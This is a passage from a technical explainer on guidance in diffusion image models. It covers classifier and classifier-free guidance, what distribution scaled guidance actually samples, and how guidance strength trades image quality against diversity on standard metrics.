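The sampler then takes an ordinary DDIM step, using the guided noise both to compute the denoised average and to mix noise back in. Guidance shifts the denoised average by s g (1 - a)/sqrt(a).

In the toy case with clean values of -1 and +1, the network predicted a noise of 0.10 at a = 0.5 and a noised value of 0.5. The gradient there is 0.55, so with s = 1 the guided noise is -0.29, which is the noise that must have been added if the clean value was +1. The denoised average moves from 0.61 to 1 because the prediction no longer averages in the other class.

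For short steps, both forms of guidance agree with the reverse equations. Guidance shifts each sample by b g per step in the stochastic sampler, because Σ is then close to the forward variance b. The deterministic sampler halves this shift, as it does the score term.

### The algorithm and its cost

The guided stochastic sampler runs as follows.

1. Choose the class y and the scale s, and draw x_T from a standard normal distribution.
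2. Run the generator on x_t to get the predicted noise and Σ, and compute μ = (x_t - b × predicted noise / sqrt(1 - a)) / sqrt(1 - b).
3. Run the noisy classifier on x_t, take the log of its probability for y, and backpropagate to the pixels to get g.
4. Draw x_(t-1) from the Gaussian with mean μ + sΣg and variance Σ.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at each lower noise level until t = 0.

Strictly, x_T should be drawn from the distribution of noised corgi images, but so little of any image remains at level T that a standard normal is almost the same. For the deterministic sampler, steps 2 and 4 change so that the generator supplies only the predicted noise, and the sampler computes the guided noise and takes a DDIM step. Dhariwal and Nichol used this version for their fast 25-step runs.

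Each sampling step takes one pass through the generator, plus a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. The classifier can be much smaller than the generator. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier had 54 million parameters and their generator had 554 million.

Training the classifier took 46 days of computing on one V100 graphics card, compared with 916 for the generator. Training the classifier for less time seems to reduce quality only slightly. With a partly trained generator, cutting the classifier's training from 46 days to 14 raised the FID from 6.49 to 6.68.

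Their measurements also show how well the Bayes identity holds with learned networks. With s = 1, a generator trained without labels plus the guidance gradient should match an unguided generator trained with labels. At 256 by 256 pixels, the guided generator had an FID of 33.0 and the labelled one 10.9. Without guidance, the unlabelled generator did better, at 26.2. So the sum of the learned score and the classifier gradient was far from the true conditional score. The comparison can't prove which network caused the error, but the FID got worse when the gradient was added, which suggests it was the classifier.

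### Langevin dynamics at a fixed noise level

Guidance has a simpler interpretation if the noise level stays fixed. Suppose a sampler runs Langevin dynamics at a single level t, with the guidance gradient multiplied by s:

x' = x + (e/2) (score_t(x) + s g_t(x)) + sqrt(e) z

The sum in brackets is the score of the density proportional to

p_t(x) p_t(y | x)^s

because the log of p_t(y | x)^s is s times log p_t(y | x). With exact inputs, very small steps and enough time, guided Langevin dynamics therefore settles on this density exactly, for any s of zero or more.

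At s = 1 the result is the conditional density at level t. Larger values of s put more weight on points where the classifier's probability for y is highest. In the two-class example with m = 2, raising s from 1 to 2 multiplies the class density by another factor of p(y | x), up to a constant. That factor is 0.9997 at the centre of the class and 0.5 at x = 0, so it mostly lowers the density in the tail nearest the other class.

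With an exact gradient, samples also no longer cross slowly between separated groups. In the earlier example of two humps at (-5, -5) and (5, 5), guidance towards one hump with s = 1 leaves a target with a single peak. At e = 0.1, each step shrinks the average distance to that peak by 5 per cent, so a sample that starts 14 units away gets there in about a hundred steps. But this depends on the gradient being accurate at the centre of the wrong hump, where p(y | x) is below 10^-40. No training example of the right class would appear there, so a learned classifier has no such examples to fit.

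The guarantee also holds only at a fixed noise level. When s is above 1, the densities at different noise levels no longer come from a single noising process, so reverse diffusion may not end at the tilted distribution.

### Guidance without a classifier

The Bayes identity also gives the guidance gradient as the conditional score minus the unconditional score. Someone who has both scores does not need a classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, turned this into a method that uses

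guided score = unconditional score + s × (conditional score - unconditional score)

When the guidance scale s is 0, the label has no effect on sampling. At s = 1, the sampler is an ordinary conditional sampler. Above 1, it uses a score extrapolated from the unconditional score past the conditional one.

One network supplies both scores. During training, Ho and Salimans replaced the label at random with a blank marker, so the network also learned to denoise without a label. Dropping 10 or 20 per cent of the labels worked about equally well, and dropping half worked worse. To sample, they ran the network twice at each step, once with the label and once with the blank marker, and combined the two noise predictions.

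The conditional score minus the unconditional score is the gradient of an implicit classifier's log-probability for y, where the probability is proportional to p_t(x_t | y) / p_t(x_t). In the two-class example at x = 0.5, this difference is 1.5 - 1.023 = 0.477, the same guidance gradient as before. With exact scores, classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance therefore follow the same equations at every noise level and every scale. A mathematical result about one also applies to the other, including those that Bradley and Nakkiran prove for classifier-free guidance.

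Papers define the guidance scale differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. Ho and Salimans use the weight w = s - 1, so w = 0 gives the conditional score alone. The same offset appears when a classifier guides a generator trained with labels, because the generator's conditional score already contains the gradient once. A classifier scale of 1 on such a generator corresponds to s = 2 on a generator trained without labels.

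The equivalence is only approximate for learned networks. A classifier outputs a probability, so its guidance term is always the gradient of some function. A score network outputs a vector that need not be the gradient of any function, and the difference between two of its outputs is generally not the gradient of any classifier's log-probability. In that case the exact result for Langevin dynamics does not apply, because there may be no density with the guided score.

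Ho and Salimans note that classifiers derived from a generative model through Bayes' rule often perform worse than classifiers trained directly, so it was not obvious that the implicit classifier's gradient would be useful. The evidence for it comes from experiments, which showed a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to that of classifier guidance.

Classifier-free guidance is simpler to train, since it needs only a small change to the generator's training and no second network. It usually takes more compute to run, because each step needs two passes through the large generator. On ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels, Ho and Salimans reached an FID of 2.43 with 256 steps, compared with 2.97 for Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model with 250. With 128 steps, which makes the number of generator passes about equal, Ho and Salimans's best FID was 3.02.

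Classifier-free guidance needs the property's labels while the generator is training, so a new kind of label means training the generator again, at least in part. Classifier guidance needs only a new classifier, trained on labelled examples with noise added.

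## What distribution results when the gradient is scaled up?

With an exact classifier and s = 1, guidance draws samples from the class density p(x | y). Most users set s higher, and they usually assume that the samples then come from the tilted distribution, whose density is proportional to p(x) p(y | x)^s. This assumption rests on the argument given above for Langevin dynamics, that s times the gradient of log p(y | x) is the gradient of log p(y | x)^s. By Bayes' rule, the tilted density is also proportional to p(x | y)^s p(x)^(1-s), the form that papers on classifier-free guidance use.

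From here on, s means the total power, so guiding a generator trained with labels at scale 1 counts as s = 2.

### Noise first or tilt first

The argument about logarithms applies at each noise level separately. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) correctly uses it this way, treating the guided score at level t as the score of a tilted version of the density at that level. But reverse diffusion passes through many levels, and its usual guarantee requires the scores of a single clean density with increasing amounts of noise added. To be guaranteed to reach the tilted distribution, it would need the scores of that distribution after noising. The guided scores instead belong to densities that are noised first and then tilted.

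The order matters, as a Gaussian example from Bradley and Nakkiran shows. The general density is N(0, 2), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, and the density of samples with the chosen property is N(0, 1). Up to constants, the log of the tilted density is

-s x²/2 - (1 - s) x²/4 = -(s + 1) x²/4

so the tilted distribution is a Gaussian with variance 2/(s + 1), which is 0.5 at s = 3. Noising it to a = 0.5 gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75. In the other order, noising turns the original variances of 2 and 1 into 1.5 and 1. Tilting those two Gaussians with s = 3 gives an inverse variance of 3/1 - 2/1.5 = 1.67, and so a variance of 0.6. The guided sampler follows the score of the narrower density.

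*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to a 2023 paper by Yilun Du and colleagues. Some methods papers now acknowledge it. For example, *REPA-G* (2026), which steers generators with image features, notes that classifier guidance does not exactly target the tilted distribution and gives extra assumptions under which it would.

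### A case with an exact answer

A mismatch at intermediate steps is not enough to determine the sampler's final distribution. In the Gaussian example, Bradley and Nakkiran calculated that distribution exactly, assuming perfect scores and infinitely small steps, so neither learning errors nor step size can explain the result.

The derivation is simplest if the noise is added without shrinking the sample. Let v be the variance of the added noise. The noised densities are N(0, 2 + v) and N(0, 1 + v), and the guided score is -x h(v), where

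h(v) = s/(1 + v) + (1 - s)/(2 + v)

When v falls by a small amount dv, the deterministic sampler moves x by dv/2 times the guided score, which multiplies x by 1 - h(v) dv/2. Over many steps, x stays proportional to the square root of

m(v) = (1 + v)^s (2 + v)^(1-s)

because the slope of log m(v) is h(v). When v is very large, m(v) is almost equal to v, which is also the variance the sampler starts with. The variance of the samples is therefore m(v) all the way down, and at v = 0 it is 2^(1-s).

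The stochastic sampler pulls twice as hard and adds fresh noise of variance dv at each step. The stronger pull makes x shrink in proportion to m(v) instead of its square root, so noise of variance dv added at level v contributes only dv × m(0)²/m(v)² to the final variance. The starting noise shrinks to nothing, and the final variance is

m(0)² × (integral of 1/m(v)² from v = 0 to infinity)

Substituting u = (2 + v)/(1 + v) turns the integral into ∫₁² u^(2s-2) du, which equals (2^(2s-1) - 1)/(2s - 1). Multiplying this by m(0)² = 2^(2-2s) gives a final variance of (2 - 2^(2-2s))/(2s - 1).

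| s | Tilted distribution, 2/(s + 1) | Stochastic sampler | Deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.583 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3875 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.105 | 0.002 |

At s = 1, the stochastic and deterministic samplers both produce the tilted distribution. For s > 1, they produce distributions that are narrower than the tilted one and different from each other. For large s, the stochastic sampler's variance is about 1/s, half the tilted distribution's variance of about 2/s. One sentence in Bradley and Nakkiran's paper gives the stochastic sampler's variance as twice the tilted variance, which contradicts their own formulas. The deterministic sampler's variance halves each time s increases by 1.

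Splitting the stochastic sampler into a deterministic step and a Langevin step explains the order of the columns. The guided deterministic steps make the distribution of samples too narrow at every noise level. The Langevin steps move it back towards the tilted density at the current level, but don't run long enough to reach it.

### Stochastic guidance as a conditional step plus a Langevin step

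There is a second way to split the same sampler, and Bradley and Nakkiran's main theorem rests on it. Write U for the unconditional score and g for the guidance gradient. With small b, one guided stochastic step changes x by

(b/2) x + b (U + s g) + sqrt(b) z

The pull in the middle is the sum of two parts:

b (U + s g) = (b/2) (U + g) + (b/2) (U + (2s - 1) g)

The first part, together with the rescaling (b/2) x, is a deterministic step with the exact conditional score. The second part, together with the noise, is a Langevin step with e = b, whose target density is proportional to p_t(x) p_t(y | x)^(2s-1). This proves that, in the limit of small steps, stochastic guidance at scale s is an unscaled conditional sampler interleaved with Langevin steps towards a density in which p_t(y | x) is raised to the power 2s - 1, or 5 at s = 3.

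Other splits are algebraically possible, with a deterministic step at any scale q and a Langevin step at scale 2s - q. Choosing q = 1 is useful because the deterministic step then carries the noised class density exactly from one level to the next, so only the Langevin steps move the samples away from the class density.

In the Gaussian example, tilting the clean density with the power 2s - 1 gives a variance of 1/s, which is 0.333 at s = 3. The sampler's variance is 0.3875, between this value and the class variance of 1. The Langevin steps bring the variance most of the way to 0.333, but one step per noise level does not reach equilibrium. In general, the theorem therefore describes how the sampler moves but does not give a formula for its final distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran leave that formula as an open problem and suspect that a usable one may not exist.

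They also tested the equivalence on Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model. They compared 200 steps of stochastic guidance at scale s with 100 deterministic conditional steps, each followed by a Langevin step at scale 2s - 1. The images from both methods seemed to follow the prompt about equally strongly. Taking more Langevin steps at each level made the guidance appear stronger, as expected if a single step doesn't reach equilibrium.

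The theorem does not cover the deterministic sampler, which is more common in practice. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (Jiang and Ma, 2026) derives an exact expression for that sampler. The expression multiplies the density by the exponential of a correction accumulated along the whole sampling path, in which the difference between the scores at each noise level has weight s - 1. A sample's final density therefore depends on the noised densities along its path as well as on the clean ones. The prediction closely matched a toy model with exact scores, but evaluating the expression for a real model still requires following the paths.

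### Two classes on a line

The Gaussian example has no separate classes, so it may seem remote from corgis and teapots. The earlier pair of classes, Gaussians with variance 1 centred on -m and +m, is closer. Let r be sqrt(a), which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Putting the formulas for that example into the deterministic equation gives

dx/dr = m + 2 (s - 1) m (1 - p_t(y | x))

At s = 1 only the first term remains, so every sample moves by exactly m. The second term is the extra push from scaling up the gradient, and is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. At the start that probability is one half for every sample, because pure noise contains no information about the class. Scaling therefore pushes all samples outwards, including those that would have landed in the middle of the right class without it.

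The tilted distribution has no such push, because the classifier's probability for the class is already close to 1 at the centre of the class. Solving the equation numerically for m = 2 and s = 3 shows how large the difference is.

| Distribution | Median | Range of the middle 68 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Class density | 2.0 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| Tilted distribution, s = 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Deterministic sampler, s = 3 | 3.0 | 2.4 to 3.7 |

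Half of the guided samples lie at least one standard deviation beyond the centre of the class. Bradley and Nakkiran simulated the same kind of mixture with centres at -3 and 3. The outputs of the stochastic and deterministic samplers were also shifted, and the deterministic sampler's was lopsided as well, whereas the tilted distribution was almost exactly the class Gaussian.

*Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves two general results for mixtures of Gaussians with the same covariance, assuming exact scores. The first concerns the confidence p(y | x) of the finished sample. A guided run never ends with lower confidence than an unguided run from the same starting noise, whether the sampler is deterministic or stochastic, provided that stochastic runs also share the same random draws. As the guidance scale grows, the confidence tends to 1. This result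 requires each Gaussian to have equal variance in all directions. If there are more than two Gaussians, their centres must also lie in nearly perpendicular directions from some common point.

The second result is that guidance never increases the differential entropy of the output, a measure of how widely a density is spread. This result holds only for the deterministic sampler, but it allows any shared covariance and any arrangement of the centres. The proof uses the fact that, in such mixtures, log p_t(y | x) curves downwards or stays straight in every direction, so its gradient draws neighbouring paths together. Without guidance, the conditional sampler expands or contracts space by the same amount everywhere, so only this extra contraction can make the guided and unguided entropies differ.

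The condition on the centres matters, as Wu and colleagues showed by placing three Gaussians in a row and guiding samples towards the middle one. With coarse steps and strong guidance, the middle group split in two, because each step overshot the centre and landed on the other side. When they cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.04, the split appeared only at much higher guidance scales, and in their analysis of infinitely small steps it never appears. The threshold for splitting depends on the gradient's strength multiplied by the step size, like the step limit in Langevin dynamics.

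### Crowding at the edge of the class

If two classes do not overlap, the tilted distribution does not depend on the guidance scale s. The classifier's probability for the target class is 1 inside that class and 0 inside the other, and raising either value to the power s leaves it unchanged. Any effect of the guidance scale on the samples is therefore a departure from the tilted distribution.

In *What does guidance do?*, Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) studied two equally common classes on a line, one on the interval from α1 to α2 and the other on its mirror image, with exact scores and the deterministic sampler. They proved that as the scale grows, nearly all the samples end up close to α2, the edge furthest from the other class. The classifier does not favor that edge, since every point in the class has a probability of 1 of belonging to it.

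The samples reach the far edge in two stages. When the noise is high, the classifier is uncertain, and the scaled gradient pushes the samples past that edge. As the noise falls, the probability of the wrong class vanishes, and so does the gradient. The ordinary conditional score then brings the samples back to the edge, but they arrive too late to move much further in.

The theorem's conditions require impractically large guidance scales, above roughly 10^19,000 for classes on [1, 2] and [-2, -1], so the evidence for realistic scales comes from experiments. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two square classes in the plane and found the same swing out and back at high scales. The samples looked best at s = 4, before the swing became pronounced. A model of handwritten digits, guided towards zeros, behaved similarly. But the pattern did not appear on ImageNet, where they guided Dhariwal and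 Nichol's unlabelled generator with the matching classifier. ImageNet classes, unlike digit classes, are not nearly separable by a flat boundary, so this experiment falls outside the theorem's assumptions.

Overlapping Gaussian classes centred on -1 and 1 have no edge where samples would stop, and Chidambaram and colleagues showed that the samples move out at least in proportion to the square root of s. The square root follows from the equation for dx/dr, in which the extra push moves a sample by about s m per unit of r until r m x reaches about 1 and the classifier becomes confident. At that point r is about 1/(m sqrt(s)), so x is about sqrt(s). The peak of the tilted distribution moves out much more slowly, roughly as half the logarithm of s.

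*Angle Domain Guidance* (2025) reported related effects in a larger image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. This model denoises latents, which are compressed lists of numbers, and then decodes them into a picture. As the guidance scale increased, the latents' average magnitude grew and the decoded pictures became oversaturated. In a two-dimensional mixture, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found that a guidance weight of 5 made the groups of samples too narrow and moved some samples into regions where the original density is low.

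The detour past the edge also makes the sampler sensitive to errors in the score, because it leads through a region where training examples are rare. Chidambaram and colleagues built an extreme case with the classes on [1, 2] and [-2, -1]. Their flawed scores are exact up to a point R to the right of the class, and beyond R both equal -x, the score of pure noise. Past R the guided score is then

s × (-x) + (1 - s) × (-x) = -x

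whatever the scale. In the deterministic equation this cancels the rescaling term exactly, so a sample that gets past R stops moving and never returns to the class. For any nonzero average error in the scores, however small, a large enough scale makes this happen to almost all the samples. The numbers are again extreme: their proof sets R to ln(s - 1)/32, which lies beyond the class only when s exceeds about 6 × 10^27.

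Ordinary models degrade at much lower scales. *Guidance-Induced Activation of Score Estimation Errors in Diffusion Models* (2026) compared CIFAR-10 pictures made from the same starting noise at scales from 1 to 20. At a scale of 10, the cars were heavily saturated and had lost fine detail, and at 20, patches of colour hid much of the car. Two deterministic samplers gave similar results. The pictures alone don't show whether the damage comes from score errors or from the overshoot that occurs even with exact scores.

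### When the general model is the cruder one

In all the mixtures so far, the class is one simple component of a more complicated distribution. Pfrommer and colleagues argue that real image models are closer to the reverse. The unconditional samples from these models are poor, which suggests that the unconditional network has learned only a rough outline of the data, while the conditional network has learned several distinct kinds of picture within each class. The researchers therefore model the unconditional density as a single Gaussian and the conditional density as a mixture whose centres are all equally far from the Gaussian's mean.

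This choice makes the deterministic sampler solvable. Take the unconditional density as N(0, 1) and give the class components variance 1 and centres μ_k, all at the same distance from zero. The unconditional sampler then does not move the samples at all, and the guided equation is

dx/dr = s × (average of the centres μ_k)

where each centre has a weight proportional to its share of the mixture times exp(r x μ_k). Now consider a larger mixture with centres s μ_k and variance s. Dividing the centre by the variance cancels the factor s in the exponent, so the weights are the same, and the equation is exactly the one that generates the larger mixture. The only mismatch is at the start. Generating the larger mixture correctly would require starting noise of variance s, but the sampler starts with variance 1.

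The solution therefore combines two effects. Guidance magnifies by s whatever distinguishes each component from the unconditional mean. Because the starting noise is too narrow, it also gives too much weight to samples near the one that grows from a starting noise of exactly zero. Pfrommer and colleagues write the final density as the larger mixture times

s^(n/2) exp(-(s - 1) |z|²/(2s))

where n is the number of coordinates and z is the starting noise that leads to the sample.

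For a class with equal humps at -3 and 3, and s = 3, the larger mixture has humps at -9 and 9, each with variance 3. The guided samples on the positive side have a median of 8.1, and their middle 68 per cent lie between 6.7 and 9.4, with a longer tail towards zero. The tilted distribution also has humps at -9 and 9, but each has a variance of only 1, so guidance produces wider humps in this case.

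That seems to contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem, which rules out an increase in entropy. The results differ because the log of p(x | y)/p(x) curves upwards here, so its gradient drives neighbouring paths apart. No exact classifier could produce such a gradient, since the ratio grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed 1. The model therefore applies to classifier-free guidance with a crude unconditional network, but not to guidance by an accurate classifier.

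Pfrommer and colleagues also proved that the concentration has a limit. The factor that favours the zero-noise sample never falls off faster than a Gaussian whose variance is s/(s - 1) times that of an original component, so even at an enormous scale it can't concentrate the samples at a single point.

To test the direction of the collapse, they chose prompts whose samples split almost evenly between two kinds at s = 1, such as an animal facing left or right. They generated 512 samples at each scale with FLUX-Klein-9B, a text-to-image model. As the scale rose, more samples matched the kind in the zero-noise picture, although some of the other kind remained even at high scales. The test is approximate because they removed only the coarse patterns from the starting noise, as starting from exactly zero noise often produced artefacts.

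### Does the problem disappear in many dimensions?

Most of these examples have one or two dimensions, whereas pictures have thousands. *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* (Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues, 2025) argues that guidance at any fixed scale reproduces the class density when the number of dimensions d is high enough. The paper studies two equally common Gaussian classes with exact scores and the stochastic sampler. As d grows, each class keeps the same spread in every coordinate, but the distance between the centres grows in proportion to sqrt(d).

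Sampling then has two phases. In the first, a noised sample could still belong to either class, and guidance pushes it towards the chosen one. The second begins when r is about 1/sqrt(d), while the sample is still almost all noise. From then on the noised classes barely overlap, so the conditional and unconditional scores agree and the guidance gradient vanishes. The details of the sample form in this phase, under the ordinary conditional score. Guidance never affects directions perpendicular to the line between the centres.

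For large but finite d, the mean still overshoots by a relative amount of order 1/sqrt(d), and the variance is slightly too small. In simulations with s = 16, the shift was obvious in 2 dimensions and practically absent in 200. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also measured the distance between the conditional and unconditional scores in four image models. It rose and then decayed during sampling, as it does in the mixtures. This supports the idea of two phases, but they rescaled each curve to a maximum of 1, so the comparison does not show how much guidance remains in the second phase.

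The recovery depends on the sampler. Suppose the gradient vanishes at r = r1, leaving a sample too far out. In the stochastic sampler, the remaining steps pull it back towards the centre of the class and multiply its deviation by r1, which is tiny when the centres are far apart. In the deterministic sampler, if the class has variance 1, these steps move every sample by the same amount, so the deviation remains. In the equation for dx/dr, the extra shift hardly depends on m once the classes are well separated. At s = 3, the median sample ends about one standard deviation too far out both at m = 2 and at m = 14, which corresponds to 200 dimensions. The error falls from 49 to 7 per cent relative to the distance of the centre, but the distribution along the line through the centres is no more accurate.

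The recovery also requires classes that separate as dimensions are added. In Bradley and Nakkiran's Gaussian example, the class differs from the general density only in its width, so the two scores never come to agree. If each coordinate of a picture independently follows that example, each ends with the wrong variance. For the stochastic sampler at s = 3, the KL divergence from its output to the tilted distribution is 0.015 per coordinate, or 46 for a picture of 3,072 numbers.

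## How do quality and diversity change with guidance strength?

Later work on guidance builds on measurements by Dhariwal and Nichol, who trained two ImageNet generators at 256 by 256 pixels, one with class labels and one without, for about two million steps each. They sampled from both in 250 steps, using a classifier trained on noisy images at two guidance strengths, and computed FID against the whole training set.

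In the table, s is again the total power, so for the labelled generator it is one higher than the classifier scale.

| Generator | Classifier scale | s | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without labels | none | 0 | 26.21 | 39.7 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Without labels | 1 | 1 | 33.03 | 32.9 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Without labels | 10 | 10 | 12.00 | 95.4 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
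| With labels | none | 1 | 10.94 | 101.0 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| With labels | 1 | 2 | 4.59 | 186.7 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| With labels | 10 | 11 | 9.11 | 283.9 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

Guiding the class-conditional diffusion model at a classifier scale of 1 cut its FID by more than half and raised precision, but lowered recall. At a scale of 10, precision rose only a little further, recall fell to about half its unguided value, and most of the FID improvement disappeared.

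A finer sweep with a class-conditional generator at 128 by 128 pixels showed the same trade-off. The best FID, 2.97, came at a classifier scale of 0.5, where precision had risen from 0.70 to 0.78. Recall had fallen from 0.65 to 0.59, so diversity fell even as FID improved. At a scale of 1, FID was 3.09, precision 0.82 and recall 0.54. Higher scales continued to raise precision and lower recall smoothly.

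When Dhariwal and Nichol kept the starting noise fixed and raised the guidance scale from 0 to 5.5, some images changed drastically and others hardly at all. One would expect this if the gradient is close to zero wherever the classifier is already confident. They also compared a handful of guided samples with their nearest training images and found no copies.

### Why FID gets worse again while the Inception Score keeps rising

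FID fits one Gaussian to the features of the real images and another to those of the generated images, then measures the distance between the two. For a single feature, the distance is

(difference in means)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the feature has a standard deviation of 1 in real images and 1.3 in unguided samples, because some of those samples are broken. The second term is then 0.09. It falls to 0 if guidance narrows the samples' standard deviation to 1, but returns to 0.09 if guidance narrows it to 0.7. Strong guidance also shifts the mean. FID is therefore lowest at a middle scale, where guidance has removed many bad images but not yet too many good ones.

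The Inception Score has no such turning point. It is the exponential of the average KL divergence between each image's class probabilities and the average class probabilities over all images. With a thousand classes, the highest possible score is 1,000, and a set of images can reach it even if all the images within each class are identical.

Ho and Salimans measured both quantities for classifier-free guidance at 128 by 128 pixels. The table shows some of their results for 256 sampling steps, with their guidance weights converted to s.

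| s | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 1.5 | 2.98 | 208 |
| 2 | 7.86 | 298 |
| 3 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5 | 21.53 | 421 |

By s = 2, the FID is worse than with no guidance, although the Inception Score has more than tripled. Strong guidance would therefore look harmful in a paper that reported only FID and helpful in one that reported only Inception Score.

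### Truncation and temperature

GANs trade diversity for quality through truncation. A GAN turns a list of random numbers into an image, and truncation means drawing those numbers from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, so the generator receives only typical inputs. Dhariwal and Nichol ran BigGAN-deep, the leading GAN that uses truncation, at ten truncation levels and compared it with their guided model on images of 128 by 128 pixels.

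Guidance consistently gave a better combination of FID and Inception Score than truncation in BigGAN-deep. It also gave a better combination of precision and recall up to a certain precision, but could not match the highest precision that truncation reached. At the settings with the best FID, the guided model had higher recall than BigGAN-deep (0.59 against 0.35) but lower precision (0.78 against 0.86).

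Many generators have a simpler control, called temperature, which concentrates sampling on high-density regions. Dhariwal and Nichol tried it in their diffusion model, either by shrinking the random noise added at each step or by enlarging the predicted noise, which increases the magnitude of the score. Both methods gave blurry, smooth images, even at a temperature of 0.98, and low temperatures reduced both precision and recall. This fits the earlier observation that the peak of a density in many dimensions may look nothing like a typical sample. Guidance works better because it strengthens only the part of the score that depends on the class.

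### Why a scale of 1 made the unlabelled generator worse

The rise in FID at scale 1 suggested that the classifier's gradient was at fault. The Inception Score also fell, from 39.7 to 32.9, although the guiding classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50 per cent. Inception-V3, which was not used for guidance, apparently recognised the images less well than before. The gradient therefore seems to have changed the images partly in ways that raised only the guiding classifier's probability for the intended class.

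*Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) offers another explanation, that a low scale is too weak to move samples out of the regions where classes meet. This fits the 50 per cent figure but can't be the whole explanation, because with an exact gradient at scale 1, samples would fall in those regions no more often than real photographs of the class do. The learned gradient must therefore have been too weak or have pointed the wrong way. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* shows that this can happen even when a classifier predicts labels well.

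With a generator trained without labels, multiplying the classifier's gradient by 10 raised the classifier's probability for the desired class to nearly 100 per cent, but did not recover the distribution that scale 1 was supposed to give. The resulting FID of 12.00 is close to the unguided labelled generator's 10.94, but precision is higher and recall much lower. Guidance worked far better on the labelled generator, which had already learned the classes. With exact networks, guiding the labelled generator at scale 10 would be equivalent to guiding the unlabelled one at scale 11, so the two generators should give almost the same images at scale 10. But the measured Inception Score is 284 for the labelled generator and 95 for the unlabelled one.

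### Does guidance improve images or only please the measures?

Ho and Salimans objected that, in all these results, classifier guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score merely by fooling the classifier that both metrics use. Guidance follows a classifier's gradient, and so does an adversarial attack, which alters an image until the classifier mislabels it, often without any change that a person would notice.

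Their classifier-free results are evidence against this. That sampler doesn't use a classifier's gradient, yet it produced a similar trade-off between the two measures, so large gains on both are possible without such an attack. But this doesn't prove that the gains from classifier guidance were free of such effects, and the puzzle at scale 1 suggests that a classifier's gradient can be misleading.

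Guidance also improves FD-DINOv2, which is computed like FID but takes its features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, instead of the Inception-V3 classifier. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) reports results for EDM2, a family of ImageNet generators from Nvidia. For the small model at 512 by 512 pixels, classifier-free guidance lowered FD-DINOv2 from 68.64 to 52.32 and FID from 2.56 to 2.23. The relative improvement is larger for FD-DINOv2, so the benefit does not depend on using Inception-V3 features.

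The general worry is still justified, because guidance can target a measure directly. *Towards More General Control of Diffusion Models Using Jeffrey Guidance* (2026) steered samples so that their Inception features matched those of the training images. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FID from about 5.88 to 2.55 against the training images and from 9.76 to 6.71 against the test images, but guidance stronger than that raised it again. The most effective version applied guidance only at the last denoising step, when it can hardly affect what the picture shows, so a large drop in FID need not mean a visibly better set of images.

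Text-to-image research has a similar problem with preference models, networks trained to predict which picture people would prefer. *Guidance Matters* (2026) raised the scale of classifier-free guidance in Stable Diffusion XL from 5.5 to 20 for the prompt "An astronaut riding a horse". The score from HPS v2, a popular preference model, rose from 31.45 to 32.60 although image quality declined. Most of the measures the paper tested also rose with the scale over this range, but PickScore and an aesthetics predictor did not.

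To see how much this bias had inflated the results of newer guidance methods, the study split each method's change to the predicted noise into two parts, one along the direction of ordinary classifier-free guidance and one perpendicular to it. The length of the first part gives an effective guidance scale. The study then compared eight methods with ordinary guidance at their effective scales. All eight won much less often than in the usual comparison, and raising the ordinary scale could compete with most of them. The study also designed a method that randomly blanks words in the prompt to create a weaker condition. This method scored well in the usual comparison without really improving the images.

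### Guiding only at middle noise levels

Much of the overshoot described in the previous section happens at high noise, so lowering the guidance strength there may keep more diversity. Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, therefore set s to 1 outside a chosen range of noise levels and kept it higher within that range.

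The first test used a one-dimensional example with exact scores. Applying guidance with s = 6 at every noise level almost completely eliminated one of the two groups in the target class. Turning guidance off at high noise brought the group back, while turning it off at low noise made little difference.

Real models behaved similarly. For the largest EDM2 model at 512 by 512 pixels, the best FID was 1.40, compared with 1.81 for ordinary classifier-free guidance. It came from guiding only 6 of the 32 sampling steps, at signal shares between about 0.28 and 0.97. The best guidance scale rose from 1.2 to 2.0, because the sampler could use a stronger gradient where it helped without causing damage at other steps. Nearly all the improvement, measured with DINOv2 features, came from higher recall, and precision changed little.

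The finding held for another model and other numbers of steps. On DiT-XL/2, a generator with a different architecture, the FID fell from 3.04 to 2.40. Halving or doubling the number of steps for the small EDM2 model left the best interval unchanged. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also found that fading guidance in and out gradually worked no better than switching it on and off. Changing guidance at only one step at a time understated the harm, which suggests that the harm builds up over consecutive steps.

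In Stable Diffusion XL, the interval was chosen by eye, and half the steps were guided at a scale of 16. The pictures were more varied and had more natural colours than those made with ordinary strong guidance. Sampling was also more than 20 per cent faster, because unguided steps need only one pass through the network.

### Guiding with a weaker copy of the model

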